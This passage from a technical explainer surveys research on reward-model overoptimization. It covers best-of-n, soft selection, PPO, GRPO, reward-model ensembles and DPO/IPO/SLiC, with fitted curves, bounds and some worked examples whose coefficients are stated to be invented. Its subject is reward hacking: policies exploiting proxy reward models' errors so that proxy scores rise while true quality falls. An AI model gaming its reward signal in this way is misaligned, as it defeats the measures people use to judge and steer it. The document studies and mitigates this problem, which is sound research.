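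They could not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. These looked almost linear in d but curved slightly, and a linear fit predicted them poorly.

### How proxy size and data move the peak

Both a and b changed smoothly with proxy size, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which Gao and colleagues interpret as mostly reflecting the proxy's failures on unfamiliar responses. If a stays the same, halving b doubles both the peak's height and the d at which it occurs, so the KL at the peak quadruples. If the peak moved from 2 nats to 8, the best n would rise from 19 to about 8,100.

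More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size had a validation loss close to chance (0.693), and optimizing against them barely improved gold reward. With more data than that, proxies of every size improved, and larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655. Surprisingly, larger proxies did not need much less data to get past the 2,000-comparison threshold. Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted this finding, so it may be specific to their setup.

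They also suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of data. Gold scores at n = 1,000 weakly supported this.

At least in this setup, the KL at which gold reward peaked depended mainly on the proxy and much less on the size of the policy. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The comparison covered only two policy sizes, but the result was similar with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

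### A single prompt

The parabola describes an average over many prompts, and a single prompt can look very different. One of the test questions was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n returned these answers as n grew:

| n | Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
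| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used to stir or move liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Up to n = 1,000 this looks like ordinary overoptimization. Best-of-n selects the right answer at n = 10, then selects worse answers with higher proxy rewards. But gold reward then recovers and is highest at n = 30,000. The pothole answer also shows a flaw in the gold model, which scores it above the sponge answer. Some of the variation between rows is luck, since each row shows one draw, but no single n will be best for every prompt.

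### Peak gold reward and the number of comparisons

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the experiment with much larger models and measured the effect of dataset size more precisely. Their gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the reference policy was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, sampled at temperature 1. For each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, they sampled 600 responses and formed 300 pairs. The number of comparisons M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They evaluated every proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, which allows n up to 8,192, or a KL divergence of 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n.

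Their theory predicts that this peak reward grows roughly with √(log M). The data ceiling from the previous section already has this form, since it is the reward from choosing the best of at most 2M responses. M comparisons are also enough to rank about √(2M) responses fully by comparing every pair. The best of m normally distributed rewards exceeds their average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations, so choosing from 2M responses instead of √(2M) increases this gain by a factor of only about √2.

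To test this, they fitted four functions of M, each with a free intercept and slope, to the peak rewards of ten proxies trained on different amounts of data. They did this with two selection methods, best-of-n and exponential tilting, and with noiseless and noisy labels, except that the 4-billion-parameter proxies had only noiseless labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each function explains, for the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies and for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxies trained on noisy labels:

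| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | noiseless | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noiseless | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |

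With noiseless labels, √(log M) also fitted the larger proxies well, with an R² of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters for both methods, and 0.972 and 0.970 at 4 billion. For these proxies it predicted significantly better than log M. For the smallest proxies the two were statistically indistinguishable, and with noisy labels log M had a slightly higher R². Aouad and colleagues suspect that when labels are noisy, it takes more data for the predicted pattern to become clear.

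The experiments rule out reward growing in proportion to M or √M, but they don't show whether it grows with √(log M) or log M, and the difference matters for extrapolation. Suppose a developer wants to repeat the improvement that came from going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. That would take 150 million comparisons, another 500-fold increase, if reward grows with log M, and about 1.2 billion if it grows with √(log M).

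The second method, tilting, only reweights the 8,192 sampled responses and trains no policy, so the agreement between the two methods doesn't show that PPO follows the same law. The proxy datasets also grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, from two prompts in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The trend with dataset size therefore combines the effects of more comparisons and more varied prompts.

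The fits also describe the peak's height, whereas the recommendation to let the KL budget grow with log M is about its location. In Gao and colleagues' parabola, the height equals a/2 times the peak's distance d. If a did not depend on the amount of data, a height that grows with √(log M) would mean a peak KL that grows with log M. But they found no clean trend in a as data increased, so the recommendation still needs a direct test. And where gold reward is still rising at n = 8,192, the highest measured reward underestimates the true peak.

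### Why a large n fails

A proxy can be almost perfect and still fail at large n. Suppose its score equals the gold reward for 9,999 responses in 10,000. Ordinary responses score 0.5, and one response in 100 is good and scores 0.9. The remaining one in 10,000 is worthless, with a gold reward of 0, but the proxy scores it 1. Best-of-n returns a worthless response whenever the sample contains one:

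| n | Chance of returning a worthless response | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.75 |
| 380 | 4% | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.33 |
| 60,000 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

Gold reward peaks at n ≈ 380. Until then, it rises because extra samples mainly help to find a good response. After that, it falls because they mainly help to find a response that the proxy reward model overrates.

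Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a general bound. Let ε² be the proxy's average squared error on responses from the reference policy. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as probable, so the average squared error on the responses it returns is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n. In the example ε is 0.01, so by n = 10,000 the bound allows any error from 0 to 1 and guarantees nothing. The bound is pessimistic for many proxies, but Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss does grow with ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors.

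The other part of their bound concerns *coverage*, meaning how much probability the reference policy gives to the responses of a better policy. The coverage coefficient C is the ratio of a response's probability under the better policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the better policy's responses. In the example, a policy that returns only the good responses makes each of them 100 times as probable, so C is 100. A higher C means poorer coverage, so best-of-n needs more samples to find a good response, and drawing more samples also exposes it to more of the proxy's errors.

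If the better policy raises the probability of all its responses by the same factor, the chance of missing a good response shrinks like exp(−n/C). For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues then recommend an n of about C log(1/ε), up to a constant factor. In the example this gives 460, close to the actual optimum. If the better policy favors a few responses far more than the rest, the guarantee is weaker. Even with the best n, the loss can then shrink only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while other methods can achieve a loss proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring the other factors, the loss is 0.01 instead of 0.001. The problem is that n alone controls both how widely best-of-n searches and how heavily it relies on the proxy.

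Their experiments use accuracy on test questions as the gold measure. With Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy, they applied best-of-8,192 to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A weak reward model with 1.4 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 5.6%, but three larger ones raised it by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1%. The same n can therefore greatly improve accuracy or reduce it on the same questions, depending on the reward model.

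Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare overoptimization to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value. Their equation for the peak implies that, at the best n, gold reward is uncorrelated with the logarithm of proxy rank among the responses that best-of-n returns. At a smaller n, responses with a higher proxy rank still tend to have higher gold reward, so increasing n helps.

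They also state a theorem that, for any bounded gold reward, average gold reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once, but this is too general. Suppose gold reward is 1 for the lowest 40% of responses by proxy rank, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 up to the 99.99th percentile and 0 above that. The average is then 0.41 at n = 1, 0.09 at n = 10, 0.90 at n = 1,000 and almost 0 at n = 100,000, so it changes direction twice. There will be at most one peak if gold reward rises with proxy rank up to some point and falls beyond it. This condition is plausible for an average over many prompts but may not hold for a single prompt.

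### What softened selection changes

*Soft best-of-n* draws n responses and returns response i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/T), where rᵢ is its proxy reward and T is a selection temperature. As T approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n, which returns the response with the highest proxy reward. At a very high T, it picks almost at random, so its output is close to the reference policy's. With T fixed, increasing n brings it closer to the exponentially tilted policy with β = T.

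Aminian and colleagues derive an upper bound on the KL divergence of soft best-of-n at temperature T. If proxy rewards lie between 0 and R, the bound approaches R/T as n grows, which limits how far extra samples can move the policy. The KL of ordinary best-of-n on open-ended prompts, however, keeps growing with log n.

In the earlier example, as n grows, soft selection with T = 0.05 levels off at a gold reward of 0.83 and a KL of about 4.4 nats, while the gold reward of ordinary best-of-n falls to almost zero. At about the same KL, ordinary best-of-n with n = 380 does slightly better, with a gold reward of 0.86, so the benefit of softening here is that it protects against choosing n too large.

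That protection depends on how badly the proxy overrates the worthless responses. If it scores them 1.5 instead of 1, soft selection at T = 0.05 and very large n returns them more than 99.9% of the time. Best-of-380 would be unaffected because it uses only the order of the scores. Khalaf and colleagues convert proxy scores to percentile ranks before tuning T, which removes this weakness. Their procedure also needs gold scores for a sample of responses, which must come from a better judge that is too expensive to use on every response.

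They tested soft selection with a reference policy of 1.4 billion parameters, proxies of 44 million parameters and a gold model trained on human preferences, using 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In runs where ordinary best-of-n overoptimized, soft selection with a tuned T reached the peak gold reward and avoided the decline. In some other runs, proxy scores conflicted with gold scores from the start, and the unchanged reference policy did best. Aminian and colleagues found a similar pattern on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. With a weak reward model, quality as rated by a language-model judge fell at large n, and softening reduced the drop. In their theory, softening helps little if the proxy is accurate, because it then gives up reward for no benefit.

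Huang and colleagues propose a different kind of softening, based on a chi-squared penalty. Responses below a threshold get no weight, and above it the weight grows linearly with proxy reward instead of exponentially. In the example, with the threshold at 0.5, a worthless response gets a weight of 0.5 and a good one 0.4. Because good responses are 100 times as common, the method returns a worthless one only 1.2% of the time, and the average gold reward is 0.89, higher than best-of-n reaches at any n. Raising the proxy score of the worthless responses to 1.5 lowers the average only to 0.88.

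On GSM8K with the weak reward model, this method raised accuracy by 0.9%, while best-of-8,192 lowered it by 5.6%. With the two best reward models, it did slightly worse than best-of-n, by less than the margin of error. The comparison favors the new method because Huang and colleagues chose the best penalty strength for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. With the weak reward model, accuracy rose with n before falling, so tuning n would have avoided at least some of the loss.

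## PPO: where gold reward peaks, and how it compares with best-of-n

PPO changes the policy in thousands of small updates and can move it much further from the reference policy than best-of-n can with any practical n.

### How KL accumulates

In each round of PPO, the proxy reward model scores the current policy's responses. If the run uses a KL penalty, PPO subtracts β times each response's log-ratio from its score. A second network, the value function, predicts the score from the prompt and the part of the response written so far. PPO compares these predictions with the outcome to give each token an *advantage* A, which is positive if the token led to a better result than expected.

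PPO then takes several gradient steps that make tokens with positive advantages more probable and tokens with negative advantages less probable. With ρ as the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability at the start of the round, PPO maximizes the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. At the common setting ε = 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit in that round. But the next round measures ρ from the updated policy, so the limit moves along with the policy. A token that gains 20% in every round is 6 times as probable after 10 rounds and 38 times as probable after 20. Without a KL penalty, nothing in the objective refers to the reference policy.

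This adds up quickly in an idealized version where each round finds the policy that maximizes average proxy reward minus 1/η times the KL divergence from the previous policy. By the tilting formula, each round multiplies each response's probability by exp(ηr) and rescales. After t rounds the multiplier is exp(tηr), which gives the tilted policy with β = 1/(tη). If proxy rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this policy's KL from the reference policy is (tησ)²/2. With ησ = 0.02, the KL is only 0.0002 nats after one round, but 2 nats after 100 rounds and 8 nats after 200.

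Gao and colleagues saw roughly this quadratic growth in KL when they ran PPO without a KL penalty. This suggests that successive updates push the policy in a consistent direction, because updates in unrelated directions would make KL grow only linearly with the number of updates.

### The gold-reward curve

For PPO, Gao and colleagues fitted gold reward with

R = d(a − b log d)

where a and b have different values from those in the best-of-n formula. The slope is a − b − b log d, which is zero at d = exp(a/b − 1). At that point a − b log d equals b, so the peak's height is b·d, or b exp(a/b − 1). The peak KL is exp(2a/b − 2).

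Because log d grows much more slowly than d, PPO's gold reward declines more gently after its peak than best-of-n's. At four times the KL where each curve peaks, best-of-n has lost its entire gain, while PPO keeps 61% of its maximum gain. PPO's gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times its peak KL.

The formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. If gold rewards are normally distributed, no policy can gain more than σ√2 times d, so the true slope must be finite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried other forms. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) makes the slope finite, but its predictions of gold reward at higher KL were substantially worse. They also tried d(a − b·d^γ), which becomes the best-of-n parabola at γ = 1. This form needs an extra coefficient, and the best fits had a γ so small that the curve was nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

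A single value of a fit every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxies grew. Peak KL depends exponentially on a/b, so even a modest change in b can move it a long way. With a = 0.6, lowering b from 0.3 to 0.2 raises peak KL from 7.4 to 54.6 nats. Predicting a peak beyond the data is risky for the same reason. If a/b is 3 and the estimate is 10% too high, the predicted peak KL is 82% too high. For best-of-n, the same error in a/b would make the prediction 21% too high.

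### A worked example

The following comparison uses invented coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, and a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 for PPO:

| KL (nats) | Samples needed for best-of-n | Best-of-n gold reward | PPO gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| 9.9 | 54,000 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 25 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 0 | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | 1.4 × 10²⁴ | −3.5 | 1.48 |

Gold reward peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats for best-of-n and 54.6 nats for PPO. Best-of-n has a clearly higher gold reward at 6.25 nats, but PPO's is far higher at 25 nats. PPO also has the higher peak, at 1.48 compared with 1.25 for best-of-n.

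The last two rows are hypothetical for best-of-n, because nobody can draw 200 billion responses to a prompt. In practice, the two methods can be compared at equal KL only up to about 10 nats, and with these coefficients PPO's gold reward is still rising at that point.

### The measured comparison

Gao and colleagues found the same general pattern for PPO as for best-of-n, using the same reference policy and proxies. PPO without a KL penalty needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to overoptimize. Their explanation is that best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its KL grows only with log n, whereas each PPO step starts from where the last one ended. They show the peaks only in plots, with a different KL range for each method.

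This explains why PPO moves so far from the initial policy, but not why it gains less proxy reward per nat of KL. The idealized PPO above passes through the tilted policies, so at equal KL it would gain slightly more proxy reward than best-of-n. The problem therefore seems to come from how PPO searches, not from its objective. Much of real PPO's KL must come from changes that add little proxy reward. Likely causes include noisy advantage estimates and shared weights, since an update that improves the answer to one prompt also alters the answers to others.

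Other sources report the same ordering. Aminian and colleagues cite earlier work in which best-of-n often achieved a better trade-off between win rate and KL than KL-regularized reinforcement learning. Lambert describes PPO's KL as much higher than best-of-n's.

PPO and best-of-n look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Both directly increase the proxy reward, and this comparison leaves out policy changes that don't affect it. Early in training, PPO still needs a higher proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later reaches a higher peak gold reward. Gao and colleagues don't explain either difference.

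Proxy reward is also an imperfect common axis. Each reward model has its own scale, so a one-point gain under one proxy can mean something quite different under another. And a DPO policy has no proxy score unless researchers grade it with a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization between algorithms, because PPO and best-of-n differ so much in KL. They found KL much more reliable for comparisons within one algorithm. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, under both PPO and best-of-n. Under PPO, the larger policy had moved less from its starting point after the same number of steps, so the two peaks would have been at different places on a plot against training steps.

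### What a KL penalty changes

The PPO runs in this comparison had no KL penalty (β = 0). Gao and colleagues varied β in a separate experiment, with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. With a larger β, the policy's KL leveled off during training, but gold reward at a given KL was the same for every β. They therefore liken the penalty to early stopping, because it only limits how far KL rises.

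The idealized PPO behaves the same way. With a penalty, the policy after each round is still the reference policy tilted by a factor exp(s·r). Each round changes s to (s + η)/(1 + βη), so s approaches 1/β instead of growing without limit. The policy follows the same path as before and converges to the tilted policy for that β.

In the real runs, unlike in this ideal, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but didn't measurably raise the gold reward. This widened the gap between them, so Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of their other experiments. Perhaps the penalty discouraged changes that didn't affect the proxy score, which left more of the KL for changes that exploited the proxy's errors. Gao and colleagues were puzzled that the implicit restraint in PPO's objective, which keeps each policy close to a recent one, appeared to cause less overoptimization than an explicit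 penalty.

They warn that their result on the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings), which they mostly left at their defaults. Lambert makes the opposite claim, that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL, although training may need more steps to reach that KL.

Comparing final policies can't settle this disagreement. For example, *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered PPO's proxy reward and increased its win rate. Stopping the run with the weaker penalty earlier would produce the same result if that run had already passed its peak. A proper test would compare the two runs' gold rewards at the same KL.

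### Retraining the reward model

Developers can also stop PPO partway, collect new preferences on the current policy's responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. They assumed that a and b stay the same in each round and that the distances d add up, as they would if PPO kept moving in one direction. Splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds then gives

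R = d(a − b log d + b log k)

so retraining adds b·d·log k. With the invented PPO coefficients, four rounds to a total of 25 nats would double the gain in gold reward, from 1.39 to 2.78.

The formula can't hold for large k, because it predicts that the gain grows without limit as the rounds get shorter. Each round would then cover only the region near d = 0, where the fitted curve is unrealistically steep. Gao and colleagues expect the estimate to fail below some minimum distance, but they don't know what that distance is.

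### Label noise and reward-model ensembles

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n and PPO with openly available models. The policy was a Pythia language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model labeled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. To imitate disagreement among human labelers, they also trained proxies on a version of the data with 25% of the labels reversed.

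They ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring the responses took about 700 A100 GPU hours. Even so, they found best-of-n overoptimization difficult to observe without label noise, so they used noisy labels. They ran PPO for 3,000 steps in most experiments, and gold reward declined when they optimized far enough.

Most PPO runs stayed below a reported KL of 150, which isn't comparable with the 8.4 nats for best-of-n. To reduce noise and avoid negative values, Coste and colleagues estimated PPO's KL as half the average squared log-ratio, which is accurate for small log-ratios but can be far too high for large ones. If the log-ratios of whole responses are roughly normally distributed, a true KL of K gives a reported value of K + K²/2, so a reported 150 would mean about 16 nats. Squaring each token's log-ratio before summing would be much more accurate,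 but it's unclear from the paper's formula whether they did this. Their results therefore show that both methods can overoptimize, but not how far apart the peaks are in KL.

Coste and colleagues mainly wanted to test *ensembles*, groups of reward models whose scores are combined. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score (worst-case optimization), or the average minus a multiple of the variance (uncertainty-weighted optimization). The last two are conservative because one low score can prevent a response from being rated highly.

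With 44-million-parameter proxies, both conservative methods prevented overoptimization in best-of-n up to 8.4 nats, with or without label noise. Averaging the proxies' scores did not prevent it when labels were noisy. Compared with the average single-proxy result, ensembles raised final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

The conservative methods reduced overoptimization under PPO, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty of β = 0.01, which did not notably reduce performance. With noisy labels, a single proxy needed β = 0.2 to prevent overoptimization, and that penalty reduced performance a lot. An ensemble can therefore prevent overoptimization over the whole range that best-of-n reaches and still fail to prevent it under PPO, so a reward model that looks safe in a best-of-n test may not be safe to train against.

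The large loss of gold reward at β = 0.2 seems to conflict with the idea that a penalty only stops PPO early, because some β should then stop it near its peak with little loss. Coste and colleagues averaged the single-proxy results over five proxies, which may explain the discrepancy. If gold reward peaked at a different KL distance for each proxy, a β large enough to prevent overoptimization in all of them would stop some runs too soon.

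With noisy labels, the variance between the five proxies' scores grew about 2.5-fold while PPO optimized their average, but by only about 20% under uncertainty-weighted optimization. Unless the score penalized disagreement, then, PPO moved toward responses on which the proxies disagreed. But an ensemble can't detect errors that all its members share, and proxies trained on the same data probably share some.

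Of the five proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest validation loss didn't overoptimize under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did. The losses differed only slightly, so this is weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' suggestion that two proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust. Still, it suggests that validation loss can't identify which proxy will fail.

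### Newer models and GRPO

Several more recent experiments confirm that gold reward rises and then falls under PPO, but they don't measure whether it peaks at a higher KL than under best-of-n. Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, trained policies for 3,000 steps with β = 0.01, using four open models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. With an ordinary proxy based on TinyLlama-1.1B, gold reward rose early and then collapsed, while the proxy reward kept trending upward. Their proposed reward model, which merges several expert networks into one, kept gold reward much higher, but gold reward still declined after peaking.

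Their gold model was a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same human preference data as the proxies. Unlike in Gao and colleagues' design, the gold model and proxies could therefore have learned the same mistakes, which would hide some overoptimization. The observed collapse is still convincing, but the peak could come later than it would with an independent gold model.

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports overoptimization with an 8-billion-parameter gold model, both for ordinary PPO and for PPO with worst-case optimization. This agrees with Coste and colleagues' finding that a conservative ensemble isn't enough on its own to prevent overoptimization. Overoptimization began earlier when the proxy was trained on a smaller dataset and was less accurate.

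These two studies plot gold reward over the course of training. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) plots gold reward against KL instead. It runs 6,000 PPO steps on a 410-million-parameter policy, groups the results from all random seeds by KL and averages the gold reward in each group, so runs whose KL grows at different rates can be compared. *APLOT* plots best-of-n against KL on newer models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but its PPO experiments are a separate test. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) uses Qwen3 models but trains them with an online form of DPO, so its results don't apply directly to PPO.

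GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is related to PPO but doesn't need a value function. It samples several responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage by comparing its reward with the group's average. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a basic GRPO run improved at first, but its KL rose steadily, its responses became extremely short and its training reward collapsed. Because the training reward fell too, this was a training failure rather than overoptimization. With a minimum response length, KL stayed close to zero and training was more stable. In a further revised version, reward grew the most and the most consistently, also with KL near zero. At least in this setting, a policy-gradient method could increase its reward without moving far from the reference policy. PPO's high KL in the 2022 experiments may therefore partly reflect how those runs were set up.

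## DPO, IPO and SLiC: evidence that they overoptimize too

In experiments, the gold reward of direct alignment algorithms also rises and then falls as KL grows. They overoptimize even though they train on preference pairs with a loss that resembles ordinary supervised learning, and have no separate proxy reward that could keep rising while quality falls.

### From the closed-form optimum to the DPO loss

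DPO starts from the exponentially tilted policy π*, the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. Taking the logarithm of its formula and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward difference that the Bradley-Terry model uses. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l,

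r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = βΔ

where the margin Δ is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one:

Δ = log[π*(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π*(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

DPO puts the policy being trained in place of π* and applies the usual loss for reward models:

L_DPO = −log σ(βΔ)

DPO fits a reward model whose scores come from the policy's own probabilities. If the fit were perfect for all possible responses, the policy would already be optimal for that reward, and no reinforcement learning would be needed.

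Suppose training raises the log-probability of a preferred summary by 2 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 3, giving a margin of 5. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward model then gives the preferred summary a 62% chance of winning, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.47. The loss would be the same if the two log-probabilities had fallen by 4 and 9 nats, because it depends only on the difference between the two changes.

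### IPO and SLiC

IPO and SLiC keep the margin but replace the logistic loss:

L_IPO = (βΔ − 1)²

L_SLiC = max(0, 1 − βΔ)

In the form of IPO that Rafailov and colleagues use in their 2024 study, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1/β. The rest of this section uses the same form. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) and some other papers write the loss as (Δ − 1/(2β))², where Δ is the margin, so the target is 1/(2β). A β of 0.05 in that form therefore sets the same target as a β of 0.1 in the form used here.

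With β = 0.1, the three losses on a single pair are:

| Margin Δ | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 1 | 0 |

DPO's loss keeps falling as the margin grows, though by less and less. SLiC's loss stops falling once the margin reaches 10, and IPO's loss rises if the margin exceeds a fixed target. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, which introduced IPO, argued that DPO's loss doesn't effectively enforce the KL constraint because it rewards ever larger margins, and proposed the fixed target as a remedy.

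### The main experiment

Rafailov and colleagues tested all three losses on open Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on Reddit summaries to obtain a reference policy, then trained it for one epoch on about 92,000 preference pairs. They used seven values of β for each loss and model size, making 63 combinations. Each epoch took about 720 updates of 128 pairs, and the learning rate was the same for every loss.

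They evaluated the final policy and four evenly spaced intermediate checkpoints from each run. For each policy, they generated summaries of 256 held-out posts at temperature 1 and estimated the KL from the reference policy. GPT-4 Turbo compared these summaries with those in the dataset, in random order because such judges can favor one position. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small drop between two checkpoints could easily be noise. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the pattern across many runs.

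### Win rate against KL

For all three losses, win rate rose with KL, peaked and then fell. The same happened within individual runs. With a weak KL constraint, win rate in most runs of the 6.9-billion-parameter model peaked within the first quarter of the epoch, then fell while KL kept growing. The smaller models behaved similarly.

A quarter of an epoch is only about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150. The policy had trained on each preference pair at most once by then, so the decline doesn't require repeated passes over the same data, which often cause supervised models to overfit.

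Model size made a large difference. The 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL values than the larger models at the same β, had a low win rate and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was the least prone to overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely changed the peak KL, but they kept the proxy fixed when they enlarged the policy. In direct alignment, a larger policy is also a larger implicit reward model, and larger proxies reduced overoptimization in their experiments too. Comparisons across the Pythia sizes are also less controlled than comparisons across losses, because each size has its own reference policy.

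DPO and SLiC performed about equally well. IPO generally ended at a lower KL for the same β and seemed less prone to overoptimization, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline. This is good evidence that IPO keeps the policy closer to the reference policy under these settings, but weaker evidence that IPO can reach a higher KL before quality falls, because it may never have reached the KL at which its win rate would begin to fall.

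Win rate also rose and then fell when Rafailov and colleagues measured KL in the other direction, from the reference policy to the trained one. They estimated this KL from the average log-ratio on held-out preferred responses, which should resemble the reference policy's own outputs because that policy had been fine-tuned on preferred responses. As this KL grows, the trained policy gives those responses less probability on average. Because win rate rose at first, a drop in that probability does not by itself show that the policy has passed its peak win rate.

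To check whether the result was specific to Pythia or to summaries, they trained Gemma 2 2B, a newer open model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. DPO and SLiC again overoptimized across different values of β. This check didn't include IPO, where a second model would have been most informative.

### What the curve fit shows

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO, R = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and R is win rate instead of gold reward. Its root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so these fits don't show that direct alignment overoptimizes in the same way as PPO.

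The two shapes are hard to tell apart over a limited range. Suppose the PPO formula holds exactly and win rate peaks at a KL of 9 nats, 20 percentage points above the reference policy. Between 1 and 36 nats, a parabola in d with a free constant can match that curve to within about 0.6 points, a fifth of the standard error of each measured win rate.

The quadratic in KL fits poorly. It rises at a finite rate from zero, while the two curves that fit better rise steeply at first, as √KL does. The first fraction of a nat therefore seems to bring an unusually large improvement, which the upper limit on reward at a given KL would also allow. But many causes of decline could produce a curve with a steep rise and a gradual fall, so we can't conclude from the fit that PPO and DPO share a mechanism.

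Because win rates and gold rewards have different units, the fitted a and b also can't be compared with Gao and colleagues' coefficients.

### Training statistics don't reveal the peak

In these experiments, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward (how often it ranks the preferred response above the rejected one) predicted win rate. A developer therefore could not have relied on either to stop training at the peak without sampling and judging responses.

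For DPO and SLiC, accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no correlation with win rate. For IPO the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models both ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. IPO models of the same size showed no visible relationship. The loss did not predict win rate any better, unlike in pretraining, where a lower loss usually means a better model.

In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) points out that the DPO loss depends only on the product of β and the margin Δ. A margin of 5 at β = 0.1 gives the same loss as a margin of 50 at β = 0.01, although the second policy's relative probabilities have changed far more.

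Kruzhilov compares two DPO runs of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one with β = 0.01 and the other with twice the β and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL differed by a factor of about three. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general instructions, differed by about 14 percentage points after a correction for length. On another dataset, a similar pair of runs differed about tenfold in KL.

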